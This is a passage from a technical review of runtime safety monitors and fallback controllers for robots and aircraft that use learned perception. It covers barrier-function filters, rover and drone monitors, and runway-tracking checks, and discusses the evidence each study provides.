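The guarantee has mathematical conditions as well as the practical ones listed for Simplex. The function h must be smooth, its slope must not be zero on the boundary, and the filter's commands must not jump as the state changes. The robot must also always be physically able to carry out at least one permitted command. The rover meets this last condition because full braking keeps h constant. The filter would not work if h were the distance alone, because braking does not immediately change how fast the distance is shrinking.

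Ames and colleagues also show that a suitable filter brings the robot back if noise pushes it slightly outside the safe set. The rover cannot rely on this because, once h is negative, full braking can only stop h from falling further, and the rover hits the obstacle. The rover therefore needs a margin from the start.

### When a learned detector supplies the distance

Both the switch and the filter need the distance to the obstacle. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that classical barrier filters implicitly assume full perception of the surroundings. Suppose a detector places a wall 2.2 m ahead when it is 1.7 m away. At 3 m/s the rover appears to have 0.325 m to spare, so a Simplex rule lets it continue, although it can no longer stop in time. The safety proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes an accurate distance measurement.

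If engineers can justify a limit on the error, they can add it to the required distance. Suppose the rover measures its speed as 3 m/s. The measured speed is at most 0.2 m/s too low, and the estimated distance is at most 0.5 m too long. The rover could be moving at up to 3.2 m/s, so it needs 0.8 m for the delay, 1.28 m for braking and 0.5 m for the distance error. It must therefore start braking when the estimated distance is 2.58 m, instead of 1.875 m.

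The difficult part is justifying the 0.5 m error limit. Neither an average error nor a limit that holds in most frames is enough. If the error exceeds the limit in one frame in a thousand, then at ten frames a second this happens about every 100 seconds. A limit measured in clear air may also be far too small in dust. Engineers could use a larger limit whenever the oracle reports that the detector is degraded, but the guarantee would then depend on the oracle being right.

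*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) describes two kinds of existing filter that use a known limit on the estimation error. Filters that calculate a command from the estimated state and add a safety margin tend to allow collisions when the error is large. Others look for one command that is safe for every state the robot could be in. These can be too cautious when an obstacle is almost straight ahead, because the robot should steer left from some possible positions and right from others.

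The group's own filter uses the worst possible state to calculate how the safety margin would change without any command, but uses the estimated state to calculate the command's effect. Engineers can then check the chosen command against a certificate. If the remaining margin is larger than the largest error that using the estimated state could hide, the command is safe for every state within the error limit.

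The rover can illustrate the difference. Suppose its predicted distance after the delay is 3.125 m, with an error of up to 0.5 m, and its speed is 3 m/s, with an error of up to 0.2 m/s. With γ = 1, these are the braking levels that each calculation gives:

| Calculation | Braking needed |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the errors | 1.33 m/s² |
| Exact worst case over all possible states | 2.32 m/s² |
| Rober and colleagues' filter | 2.47 m/s² |
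| Rober and colleagues' filter with its certificate | 2.65 m/s² |

The filter's command to brake at 2.47 m/s² is safe here, but the certificate holds only once braking reaches 2.65 m/s². A failed certificate therefore does not prove that a command is dangerous. As a precaution, the rover could brake slightly harder until the certificate holds.

Rober and colleagues also trained a neural network to replace the worst-case calculation, which made the filter faster and less cautious. With this filter, a Unitree Go2 four-legged robot crossed a field of obstacles despite errors in its estimate of its own position, but it collided when using a standard barrier filter. The learned version has no formal guarantee, so it is a reasonable way to improve performance but not a replacement for a verified backup.

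The error can also come from satellite positioning. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) considers learned controllers that keep small drones apart when their satellite navigation is poor. It examines filtering both the controller's observations and its commands.

A safety filter also needs to estimate the velocity of moving obstacles. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026) presents a filter that tracks a set of objects that can appear and disappear as the robot's view changes. In a test with an obstacle moving towards the robot, the filter reacted early enough for the robot to avoid it. With a comparison filter that ignored the obstacle's velocity, the robot collided with it.

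### Obstacles that the detector misses

An error limit describes how far a reported position can be from the true one, so it does not cover a worker the detector misses completely. Adding 0.5 m to the distance of every detected object does not protect that worker, and a filter that uses only detected objects will let the rover drive straight at them.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) treats failed detections separately from errors in the robot's state, using the probability of detecting a dangerous area from a given relative position. It also accounts for the fact that an area that is hard to detect now will probably be hard to detect a moment later, so looking again through the same dust, for example, adds little protection. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and depends on the accuracy of the measured detection rates.

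A more cautious rule is to treat space as occupied until a sensor confirms that it is clear. The rover can then go only as fast as allows it to stop within the confirmed distance D. With a delay of 0.25 s and braking of 4 m/s², the highest safe speed in metres per second is:

v = √(1 + 8D) − 1

| Distance confirmed clear | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 0.375 m | 1 m/s |
| 1 m | 2 m/s |
| 1.875 m | 3 m/s |
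| 3 m | 4 m/s |

A lidar beam that reflects off a wall 3 m away shows that nothing blocked the beam on the way. This is better evidence of clear space than an empty list from the camera's detector, which does not count as confirmation. A beam that does not return is weak evidence, since dust may have scattered it. Small or thin objects can also fit between beams, so engineers have to decide how many beams must reach a given distance before the space up to that distance counts as clear.

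With this rule, a missed detection no longer makes the rover drive too fast to stop safely, as long as the confirming sensor is right and nothing enters the path from the side. The rule also makes the rover slower, and if dust reduces the confirmed distance to zero, the rover has to wait even if the way ahead is empty.

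## Tests on ground rovers

Langford demonstrated the two Michigan State frameworks, MoDALAS on EvoRally and Anunnaki on a much smaller rover. Both used an oracle's output to switch to a safer setting or hand control to an operator. Langford did not report how often this prevents a collision. Other groups have published failure counts for small cars, but those cars had easier tasks or drove only in simulation.

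### MoDALAS on EvoRally

EvoRally follows AutoRally, an open design from the Georgia Institute of Technology. It is 1.1 m long, can reach 27 m/s, and carries stereo cameras and a lidar. Its software runs as more than 30 ROS nodes, which exchange data over more than 200 topics. The group integrated the MoDALAS loop into this software, and Langford describes how it handles two events on a construction site:

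| | Dust cloud | Lens flare |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A dump truck raises dust as the rover approaches a worker | The sun reflects off a parked vehicle's windscreen and blinds the cameras |
| Oracle's category | 1 (degraded) | 2 (compromised) |
| New settings | Maximum speed 0.2 m/s, minimum distance 1.0 m | Maximum speed 0 |
| When the view clears | The rover restores its earlier settings | The rover restores its earlier settings |

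The dust tactic changes two path planner settings, so its effect depends on where the rover is at the time. If the rover is 0.7 m from the worker when the dust arrives, it meets the 0.5 m limit for pedestrians but breaks the new 1.0 m limit, so the planner has to move it away through the dust or stop it. Langford does not describe this case. Stopping seems safer, because the rover would otherwise be manoeuvring next to a person its detector may miss.

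A different problem with the lens flare tactic is that it could keep a rover stopped in reflected sunlight for many minutes. Langford calls the flare momentary and expects it to end when the sun's angle changes or a cloud passes. But the sun moves across the sky at about 15° an hour, so at 5 m from a flat windscreen the patch of reflected light drifts by only about 1.3 m an hour. A rover that stopped in the middle of a patch 1 m wide could wait more than 20 minutes. It might do better to stop, confirm with the lidar that the space around it is clear, and creep out of the glare. This would require changing the goal model, which allows no movement while the detector is compromised.

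The vehicle, its cameras and its control software were real, and the group also had a simulated copy of the rover. The bad weather was simulated, both in the oracle's training and in the published examples, which show a photograph of a construction site with artificial rain, dust or glare added. Langford explains what each program does in the two scenarios but gives no recorded speeds or distances, doesn't say how many drives there were, and reports none through real dust. The demonstration is therefore reasonable evidence that the programs work together, but weak evidence of how the rover would behave in real dust. It also doesn't show how the rover would behave at high speed, because the highest speed in the goal model, 0.4 m/s, is about 1.5% of the vehicle's top speed.

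### Anunnaki on a smaller rover

The Anunnaki rover is about 30 cm long and 22 cm high. It has a forward-facing camera, an ultrasonic range finder, a touch-sensitive bumper and an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small computer that can run neural networks. Its detector reached an F-score of 96.8% on people and deer in its own test environment.

Langford first tried the detector in real light. He dimmed the lighting in steps, then placed a bright lamp behind the camera or behind the objects. Detection got worse in each case, but these were single examples without scores. For the measurements, he varied the hue, saturation and lightness of the pictures at random, or added random raindrops. He tested the default detector and a replacement that Enki had prepared for each condition:

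| Condition | Default detector, F-score | Replacement, F-score | Lowest possible recall of the replacement | Oracle's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random colour and lighting | 2% | 60.7% | 44% | 83% |
| Random raindrops | 5% | 87% | 77% | 87% |

The recall column is calculated from the F-scores because Langford does not report the replacements' precision and recall separately. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so recall must be at least F / (2 − F). The lighting replacement's F-score is therefore consistent with missing up to 56% of people and deer, but also with finding nearly all of them and producing many false detections, which would be much less dangerous.

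Both replacements are large improvements, but neither justifies normal driving. For this rover, Langford counts a detector as degraded if its F-score falls by more than 5% and as compromised if it falls by more than 10%. The lighting replacement scores 36.1 percentage points below normal, so it is compromised. The raindrop replacement scores 9.8 points below normal, a relative loss of 10.1%, so it is degraded if the thresholds are in percentage points and compromised if they are relative. After switching to the raindrop replacement, the rover should at least drive slowly. In bad lighting it should still stop, unless engineers can identify the conditions in which the lighting replacement works well.

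There may be many such conditions, because 60.7% is an overall score for a wide range of lighting. If the replacement scores about 95% in mild lighting changes and almost nothing in extreme ones, an oracle trained for it could let the rover keep working through much of the evening. If it scores about 60% in all lighting, it would be of little use for safety. A plot of its score against lightness would show which pattern is closer to the truth.

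The default detector's scores of 2% and 5% also depend on how extreme the simulated conditions were, so neither score estimates how often it would fail in a real shower. A random hue change can turn a face green, which ordinary dusk does not do. On the KITTI driving pictures, about two-thirds of random raindrops were harmless, so the drops in the rover test were probably larger or the rover's detector was more fragile.

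These low scores make the oracles' 87% accuracy hard to interpret, because Langford does not give the mix of the three categories in the test. If 5% is an average over all the raindrops, at most about 6% of the drops can have left the detector close to its normal score. An oracle that classified every drop as "compromised" would then be right at least 94% of the time on the same drops, which is better than 87%. If the test instead contained equal numbers of all three categories, that oracle would be right only a third of the time, and 87% would be a good result.

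### The handover in dim light

Langford's live example uses real lighting. In bright light, the detector finds all the pedestrians in front of the rover, the oracle outputs category 0, and the rover stays in automatic mode. In dim light, the detector misses two pedestrians. The oracle outputs category 1, so the goal model fails, and Utu switches the rover to manual mode and emails the user.

The oracle's category was only 1, although the detector had just missed two people. This can happen because the category describes an average over many pictures. The handover was still cautious. Under MoDALAS's rules, the same category would only have slowed the rover to 0.2 m/s, and the rover could have kept moving towards people it had not detected.

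Langford's example supports the claim that the framework can stop automatic driving when the detector is missing people, but not his stronger conclusion that it can prevent a pedestrian collision that would otherwise occur. In automatic mode the rover also uses its ultrasonic range finder to detect obstacles, so it might have stopped in time anyway. To show that the handover prevented a collision, he would have had to repeat the drive without Anunnaki.

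The handover also works only if an operator is available, notices the change and can see well enough to drive. An email is a poor way to get the operator's attention, and a rover that keeps moving at 0.3 m/s travels 3 m if the operator takes ten seconds to respond. An operator driving from the rover's camera feed gets the same dim image as the detector, although a person may recognise more in it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning and safety, warns that a shared sensing failure can undermine both the original decision to act and the fallback. An operator standing near the rover, or a second camera that works in low light, would make the fallback less dependent on the detector's camera.

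Dusk also affects every rover on a site at about the same time. One operator may be enough for ten rovers that need help at different hours, but not if all ten switch to manual mode within a few minutes. The rovers should therefore stop and queue for an operator, and the site needs either enough operators for the evening or a plan to finish work before dark.

### Measurements missing from the rover demonstrations

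Langford's dissertation does not report these results for either rover:

- how often the rover hit or nearly hit something, with and without the framework
- how many bad conditions the oracle missed during driving, and how many false alarms it raised
- the time from a change in the light or dust to a change in the rover's speed
- how the oracle compares with a simple rule, such as slowing down in low light

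The abstract of the 2024 Anunnaki paper by Langford and colleagues gives no figures for them either.

The false alarm rate could easily determine whether the system is usable. If the lighting oracle were also wrong about 17% of pictures in good light, at 15 pictures a second it would output two or three wrong categories every second, and any one of them could trigger the fail-safe tactic. The real error rate in good light may be far lower, and a few hours of ordinary driving would give a first estimate.

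The comparison with a simple rule matters because the live example may not need a neural network. A program that averages the brightness of each picture could also detect that someone has dimmed the lights. The oracle is more likely to be useful when a bright lamp stands behind the people, because the average brightness can then look normal while the people appear as dark shapes.

One experiment could provide all four measurements. Engineers would place mannequins on the rover's route and repeat the drive in several kinds of light, with and without a lamp behind the mannequins. They would test the rover with no monitor, with the brightness rule, with the oracle, and with a permanently low speed limit. A video camera filming both the lamp and the rover's wheels would measure the delay to within about one frame. If the permanently slow rover hits as few mannequins as the one with the oracle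 and finishes its route almost as quickly, the permanent speed limit is the better design because it is simpler.

### DeepNNCar

In *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019) counted failures on a physical vehicle. Their DeepNNCar is a one-tenth-scale car from Vanderbilt University that cost $518 and runs on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer. A neural network trained on 6,000 pictures steers it around an indoor track. A conventional program also looks for the two edges of the track. It steers straight ahead if it finds both, turns fully to one side if it finds only one, and stops the car if it finds neither.

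Instead of switching between the two steering commands, as Simplex does, DeepNNCar uses a weighted average:

steering = w × network's steering + (1 − w) × edge program's steering

The group used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, to choose w and adjust the speed. The reward was higher when the car drove fast and stayed near the centre of the track. A person counted how often the car left the track in ten laps:

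| Controller | Exits at 0.35 m/s | Exits at 0.65 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Edge program alone (curves only) | 1 | 10 |
| Network alone (curves only) | About 3 | 8 |
| Weighted average (whole track) | Fewer than either at speeds below 0.35 m/s | 3 |

The group reports 60% fewer exits than with the network alone. The test is useful because it compares the complete system with each of its parts on the same car, but the number of exits is small. If two controllers were equally good and their exits were independent, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur by chance about 23% of the time.

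With a weighted average, however, the backup edge program can no longer overrule the network, whose learned weight never falls below 80%. When the network steers straight ahead and the edge program commands a full right turn of 30°, the edge program has a weight of only 5%, so the car turns right by 1.5°. Ramakrishna and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend the method only for limits that a system can occasionally break with some penalty. The method is therefore suitable for keeping a car on an indoor track but not for preventing it from hitting a worker.

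The two controllers also share a camera. The group had to control the lighting because reflections on the track made the edge program fail. That program also supplied the safety part of the reward during training, so its mistakes could have affected the learned weights too. In glare, this backup could be less reliable than the network it is supposed to correct.

DeepNNCar handles delay better than the published rover designs. It limits its speed to the distance within which it must react divided by the length of one control cycle. On this track the distance was 0.09 m and the average cycle took 130 ms, which allows 0.69 m/s. If the car sent some of its calculations to another computer and the cycle rose to 200 ms, the limit would fall to 0.45 m/s. Utu could use a similar rule to slow the rover whenever its oracle or detector falls behind.

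### Later tests on small cars and in simulation

*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) keeps the Simplex switch. Its one-tenth-scale car, F1/10, uses a model of its own motion to check while driving whether the proposed steering is safe. Researchers applied the same check to a path-tracking controller, a controller that steers towards gaps, and a neural network trained by imitation. DeepNNCar's learned weights, by contrast, are specific to one pair of controllers.

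A safety filter can also use a learned component. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), a neural network estimates how safe the car's current state is, and a barrier filter uses this estimate to correct a controller that was deliberately tuned badly for the test. A physical model car completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision, at an average of 1.07 m/s and a maximum of 1.5 m/s. If the laps were independent, this result would still be consistent with a collision rate of up to about one lap in four.

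The test also avoided the problem that Anunnaki addresses. The car's lidar lost track of the car's position at higher speeds, so the researchers used motion-capture cameras instead, and they ran the calculations on a laptop off the car. The result is evidence that the filter can correct bad driving when it has an accurate position. A construction site has no motion-capture system, and dust would affect the sensors used in its place.

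*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tests errors in perception more directly, though only in a driving simulator. Researchers ran the same 54 scenarios with three versions of the car's perception:

| Perception | Safe runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| True positions from the simulator | 54 | 0 |
| Learned perception | 9 | 45 |
| Learned perception with correction during driving | 42 | 12 |

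With true positions, the controllers drove all 54 scenarios safely, so perception errors caused the 45 unsafe runs. The correction made 33 of those runs safe and did not make any safe run unsafe. In the other 12, the perception errors exceeded the range that the researchers had derived from their data, which violated an assumption of the safety proof. The Michigan State group could run a similar comparison in its simulated copy of EvoRally before trying it with mannequins.

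A rover test should record completed trips as well as unsafe runs, because a filter can avoid collisions by never letting the vehicle finish. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) tested two ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty on a simulated F1Tenth car, with 1,000 runs each. The network located an obstacle from lidar readings. It had trained only on small round obstacles, but the tests used unfamiliar ones, such as a star. The car reached its goal in 96.1% of runs with one method, but with the other, the safety margins became so large that it got stuck in 66.3% of runs. A test that counted only collisions would count those stuck runs as successes. MoDALAS's lens flare tactic could also keep a rover from finishing its trips on a sunny site full of parked vehicles.

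## Tests on drones and other aircraft

A rover with a blinded camera can usually stop and wait. A multirotor drone can hover, but this drains its battery, and the drone drifts unless it can measure its own position. A fixed-wing aircraft can only circle, and at 20 m/s and a 30° bank it needs clear air about 140 m across to do so.

Published tests suggest that monitors can detect some problems on an aircraft early enough to be useful. However, most tests with detailed results took place in simulators, and few measured what happened when a monitor intervened.

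### Choosing a fallback in flight

If dust hides the ground from a drone's detector, the drone has three main options, and each can make the situation worse:

| Response | What it depends on | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | Battery charge and a position estimate that still works | The drone drifts if the same dust affects the camera it uses to hold its position |
| Return home | A clear route and enough charge for the wind | The drone flies further with a fault |
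| Land at once | Clear ground below | The drone lands on a person whom the detector missed |

Wind can change which option is best. A drone that flies at 10 m/s needs 200 seconds to return from 2 km away in still air, but 500 seconds against a 6 m/s headwind. A battery rule like SOTER's, which reserves enough charge to land, would not cover that trip. The drone should check whether its charge would last for the return in the measured wind, and land earlier if it would not.

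Landing safely is hard without the detector, because the drone has to check that nobody is underneath. Engineers can reduce this problem by fencing off several landing areas before the flight and storing their positions. The drone can then reach one by satellite navigation, even if its camera is useless.

The best response also depends on which part has failed. *Quadrotor Three-Motor Emergency Landing*, an experiment posted on the forum of the open-source PX4 autopilot, covers a four-rotor drone that loses a motor. The modified software identifies the stopped motor, stops sending it commands and immediately starts landing. It gives up control of the drone's heading and lets it spin, so that the remaining motors can control its tilt and descent. The aim is only to reduce the force of the impact. A drone with four working motors and a blinded detector has more time, so it could hover briefly,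 then go to a prepared landing area if the view doesn't clear.

### The cost of carrying a monitor

Chowdhury and Cleland-Huang, in *Engineering Challenges for AI-Supported Computer Vision in Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, note that developers often have to run vision algorithms on limited hardware. Adding a computer for the monitor helps, but it shortens the flight. Take a 1 kg drone that needs 150 W to hover and carries a 50 Wh battery. In an idealised hover, the power needed rises with the mass to the power of 1.5, so a 100 g computer that uses 10 W has this effect:

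| Drone | Power | Hovering time |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra computer | 150 W | 20.0 minutes |
| With its weight only | 173 W | 17.3 minutes |
| With its weight and power use | 183 W | 16.4 minutes |

The drone loses almost a fifth of its flying time, mostly because of the weight. A monitor that fits on the existing computer is therefore much more useful on a drone than on a rover, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

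### Anunnaki on a drone

Langford and colleagues demonstrated the Anunnaki framework on a drone with a vision component in uncertain environmental conditions, according to the abstract of their 2024 paper. The abstract does not name the drone, the vision task or the disturbance, and it gives no measurements. The demonstration supports the claim that the framework can work with a second kind of robot, but the abstract gives no evidence of how reliably the framework would keep a drone safe.

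An oracle trained on a rover's pictures would probably not transfer to a drone, partly because people look much smaller from the air. Suppose a drone's camera points straight down, with a 60° field of view and pictures 640 pixels wide. A person whose shoulders are 0.5 m across covers about 28 pixels from a height of 10 m, but only 9 from 30 m. Dust that has little effect on the larger image could easily hide the smaller one. Engineers would need to add height to the settings they vary when training the oracle. They would also need to check any tactic that makes the drone descend for a better view, because it brings the drone closer to the people it is meant to avoid.

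### Detecting erratic commands in PX4

The most detailed evidence on drones comes from Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*. They studied PX4-Avoidance, a program that changes the autopilot's planned route when a stereo camera shows an obstacle ahead. They asked whether the program's commands become erratic before the drone gets into danger, for example by turning it left, then right, then left again in front of a narrow gap.

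PX4-Avoidance is a conventional planning program, so the monitor, Superialist, was the only neural network in this test. Because Superialist uses only the program's commands, engineers could apply the same method to a learned planner.

The group simulated about 5,000 flights past two box-shaped obstacles. A search program moved, turned and resized the boxes to make the flights harder. The group then trained the monitor, an autoencoder, to rebuild normal sequences of commands. It works like this:

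1. The monitor takes 25 commanded headings from a five-second window. A new window starts every 2.5 seconds.
2. It corrects the jump at 180°, so that a turn from 175° to −175° counts as 10° and not 350°. It then subtracts the window's average heading.
3. The autoencoder rebuilds the sequence, and the monitor measures the error.
4. If the average error over four consecutive windows exceeds 0.3, the monitor raises an alarm.

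The group trained the model only on windows followed by 50 seconds in which the drone stayed more than 3 m from the obstacles. The monitor uses only the heading because this drone has a single forward-facing camera and must turn to look around. When the group added the drone's commanded position, the model overfitted, learning details of the training flights that did not carry over to new ones.

Three of the researchers labelled 731 test flights by hand. They counted a flight as unsafe if the drone came within 1 m of an obstacle, or within 3 m on a path that looked likely to cause a collision. The first test set came from the same search as the training flights, and the second from an earlier study:

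| | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 189 | 542 |
| Unsafe flights | 25 | 138 |
| Unsafe flights with an alarm | 13 (52%) | 120 (87%) |
| Safe flights with an alarm | 17 of 164 (10%) | 42 of 404 (10%) |
| Share of alarms that came on unsafe flights | 43% | 74% |
| Average warning before the drone came within 1 m | 50.2 s | 42.4 s |
| Average distance from obstacles at the first alarm | 3.45 m | 3.72 m |

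The monitor was very good at detecting erratic flying. It raised an alarm in 192 flights, 182 of which the researchers had labelled as erratic. It was much worse at predicting danger, because erratic flying and danger often occur separately. In 24 of the 163 unsafe flights, the drone flew smoothly into danger, so even a perfect detector of erratic commands would have missed them. In other flights, the commands were erratic for a while, but the drone then found a safe path.

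The share of alarms that are true would probably be lower in ordinary use. These tests were deliberately difficult, and about 22% of the flights were unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe, and the monitor still caught 87% of them and raised an alarm on 10% of safe flights, only about 8% of alarms would be true. The false alarm rate might be lower too, though, because a drone in open air rarely needs to change direction repeatedly. Engineers could measure that rate from a few days of routine flight logs.

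The long warning times are encouraging, but they partly reflect how slowly these drones approached the obstacles. In the first test set, the average drone was 3.45 m away at the alarm and took 50 seconds to come within 1 m, an approach speed of about 5 cm/s. A drone flying straight at a mast at 10 m/s would cover the same distance in a quarter of a second and travel 25 m between monitor updates. The monitor is therefore suitable for a drone searching for a way through a cluttered space, but not for preventing a fast collision.

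A simple rule that raised an alarm when the drone came within 3.5 m of an obstacle might have worked as well, without a neural network. Khatiri and colleagues found that the drone normally stays more than 3.5 m from obstacles, and the alarms came at about that distance. The rule might cause more false alarms, and it would fail if the distance measurement was wrong. The study does not compare the two methods.

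The group ran 731 flights but used only 74 arrangements of obstacles, repeating each about nine or ten times. The published confidence intervals treat every flight as independent, so they are probably too narrow. None of the simulations included wind or moving obstacles.

Khatiri and colleagues suggest sending the warning to the autopilot or to a remote pilot, who may be supervising up to 20 flights. If all 20 were as difficult as the test flights, about two safe flights would produce a false alarm, which one pilot could probably handle. The group has not tested whether a pilot or the autopilot could use the warning to prevent a crash. They could test this by repeating the unsafe flights and making the drone hover and then back away at the first alarm.

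### Finding where runway tracking fails

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes NASA research on a camera-guided taxiing system like the one in the Gaussian-process study. The system's neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, the angle between the aircraft and the runway. Before deployment, a tool called SYSAI finds the conditions in which the system fails. A second tool, R2U2, then checks for those conditions during operation.

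SYSAI runs the complete system in a flight simulator and records how far the aircraft strays from the centreline. It then fits a statistical model that divides the conditions into regions and predicts the result in each. For the next run, it selects the conditions that would improve the model most, mainly near the boundary between safe and unsafe regions.

One taxi run takes about three minutes, so testing every combination of ten values for each of four conditions would take 10,000 runs, or about three weeks of continuous simulation. SYSAI can save much of this time by skipping most of the runs in regions where the aircraft clearly succeeds or clearly fails, but it may miss a small unsafe area inside a region that seems safe.

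He and colleagues first varied the aircraft's starting position and heading. They counted a run as successful if the aircraft stayed within a set distance of the centreline:

| Limit | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 30 ft (9 m) | Almost none |
| 40 ft (12 m) | About half |
| 50 ft (15 m) | All |

The aircraft taxied equally well in all three rows; only the definition of success changed. Engineers should therefore base the limit on the widths of the runway and the aircraft before looking at the results. The analysis also showed that runs starting left of the centreline succeeded much more often than runs starting on the right. The group suggests this could prompt a review of the training data, the camera's position or the controller.

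*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) tested the system at different times of day. The network had trained only on pictures taken at 9 a.m. It worked satisfactorily in the morning and better around noon, but its success rate fell after 2 p.m. By then the aircraft's own shadow lay across the runway in front of the camera, and the system effectively stopped working.

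The group turned this result into a rule that allows operation only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m., which includes half an hour after the decline begins. The time of day is also a poor substitute for the sun's position. At the same hour, the shadow will fall elsewhere in another month or on a runway that points in another direction. Software can calculate the sun's angle from the date, time and location, so a rule based on that angle would be more reliable and easier to reuse.

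### Switching between two runway networks

He and Schumann also analysed camera faults, including pictures that were too dark or too bright, a fogged lens and dirt on the lens. They give the most detail on dirt, which they simulated as a black patch at different positions in the picture. They compared two networks, which turned out to have different weaknesses:

| Condition | Network 1 | Network 2 |
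|---|---|---|
| Aircraft left of the centreline | Small bias | More accurate |
| Aircraft far to the right | More accurate | Large errors |
| Dirt on the lens | Very good overall, but fails when the dirt is in certain places | Worse overall, but less sensitive to where the dirt is |

R2U2 uses these results to choose a network. If dirt appears in one of the places where network 1 fails, R2U2 switches to network 2. If neither network is suitable, it switches to a separate fallback. He and colleagues suggest that the fallback could estimate the aircraft's position from its speed and heading, or stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator. The first option works only for a short time, because a heading error of 2° at 5 m/s would make the estimate wrong by about 5 m after 30 seconds. Stopping is usually better, but it is possible only because the aircraft is still on the ground.

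The rule for choosing a network by position is vulnerable to error because it relies on the active network's own position estimate. If network 2 is active and the aircraft drifts far to the right, its estimate may be too inaccurate to show the drift, in which case R2U2 will not switch networks. Satellite navigation could provide an independent position. He and Schumann include a navigation signal, but they use it mainly for the starting position and speed and do not treat it as verified.

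Other R2U2 rules are simpler and more widely useful. The network's output must not freeze or jump suddenly, the aircraft must not swing from side to side, and R2U2 must not switch back and forth too often. Most of these rules allow short violations.

Even simple rules can contain mistakes. He and colleagues intend one rule to raise an alarm if a heading error above 10° lasts for more than ten seconds. They print it as:

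□( |he| > 10° U[0,9] |he| ≤ 8° )

Here he is the heading error, and U means "until". The formula requires the error to stay above 10° until it falls to 8° or less, within nine seconds. An error of 9° satisfies neither part, so the formula fails immediately, even if the error lasts only a moment. A version that matches the description is:

□( |he| > 10° → ◇[0,9] |he| ≤ 8° )

As with the rover's utility functions, testing the rule on both sides of each limit would reveal the mistake. Engineers should also check how far the aircraft could travel before the alarm goes off. At 5 m/s, an aircraft that is 10° off course moves almost 9 m sideways in ten seconds, so a delay that long may be too much on a narrow runway.

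The simulations are good evidence that SYSAI can find important weaknesses, such as the afternoon shadow, but much weaker evidence that the monitor works. He and Schumann describe the switching rules but do not report how often R2U2 raised false alarms, how many faults it missed, or how many failed runs would have succeeded with switching. They note that both networks worked satisfactorily in the complete system, despite their different errors, because the controller was robust. Switching may therefore help less than the comparison of the networks suggests. Repeating the runs with dirt on the lens, with and without switching, would show how much switching helps.

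### Checking runway pictures during landing

An aircraft has less time to respond when landing than when taxiing. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) addresses this by checking whether the network's output is internally consistent. The network locates known points on the runway in an image and estimates the uncertainty of each. The software uses these points to calculate the aircraft's position and attitude.

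The check adapts a method from satellite navigation, in which a receiver uses more satellites than it needs and checks whether their measurements are consistent. For example, if the network finds the four corners of a runway, it produces eight coordinates, two more than are needed to solve for the six unknowns in the aircraft's position and attitude. If one corner is badly wrong, no position and attitude will fit all four, and the software can reject the result. With only three corners, some position and attitude will usually fit even if one corner is wrong, so the check does not work.

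The uncertainty estimates must also be accurate. Suppose a corner is 6 pixels away from where the best-fitting position would put it. If the network's estimated uncertainty is 2 pixels, the corner is off by three standard deviations, which is a strong sign of a fault. If the estimated uncertainty is 6 pixels, the same distance looks normal.

The method suits small aircraft because it needs only a short calculation after the network has run. But it can't detect errors that are consistent with each other. If the network finds all four corners of a parallel runway of the same size, the corners will fit together and the aircraft may line up with the wrong runway. A separate comparison with satellite navigation could catch this. The software also needs a planned response to rejected pictures. One may not matter, but if several in a row fail the check, the aircraft should probably climb away and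 try again.

### Monitors in an aircraft development programme

Schirmer also helped to test formal monitors on a real aircraft. In *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) describe adding monitors to the electric multi-rotor aircraft of Volocopter, a German manufacturer, to detect hazardous situations and system faults. They generated the monitors from specifications in RTLola, the monitoring language described earlier, and ran them on recorded log files, in tests with simulated flight and real hardware, and in test flights.

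Testing in this order means that if a rule raises an alarm on a hundred old flights that ended normally, engineers can correct the rule before it distracts a pilot. They can then use the hardware tests to check that the monitor runs on time, and the test flights to check it with real vibration, wind and sensor noise. The work is good evidence that formal monitors can fit into an aircraft manufacturer's development process, but it doesn't show that they can predict when a neural network will miss something.

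### What would transfer to another aircraft

The studies differ in what they monitor, whether they include a response, and where they were tested:

| Work | What the monitor checks | Response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langford and colleagues, drone | A vision component | The framework manages the drone's operation | Demonstration, with no figures in the abstract |
| Khatiri and colleagues | Commanded headings | Warning only | Simulated flights |
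| He and Schumann | The network, camera, surroundings and aircraft | Switch to another network or a fallback | Simulated taxi runs |
| *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* | Whether points on the runway fit together | Reject the result | Runway pictures |
| Baumeister and colleagues | Hazardous situations and system faults | Detection | Recorded logs, hardware tests and test flights |
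| Schirmer, ship landing | The order and timing of the landing stages | Analysis after the flight | Recordings |

The methods are easier to transfer to other aircraft than their numerical limits. Another team could use SYSAI on a different aircraft if it had a realistic simulator, but the team would have to find the limits again. A new camera position, for example, would move the shadow in the picture and change where dirt matters most. Rules against frozen outputs, sudden jumps and repeated switching should also be useful on most aircraft, with new limits for each. The runway check could work at any airport where the software has the runway's dimensions, although the network's uncertainty estimates might be wrong for runways that look different from those in its training pictures.

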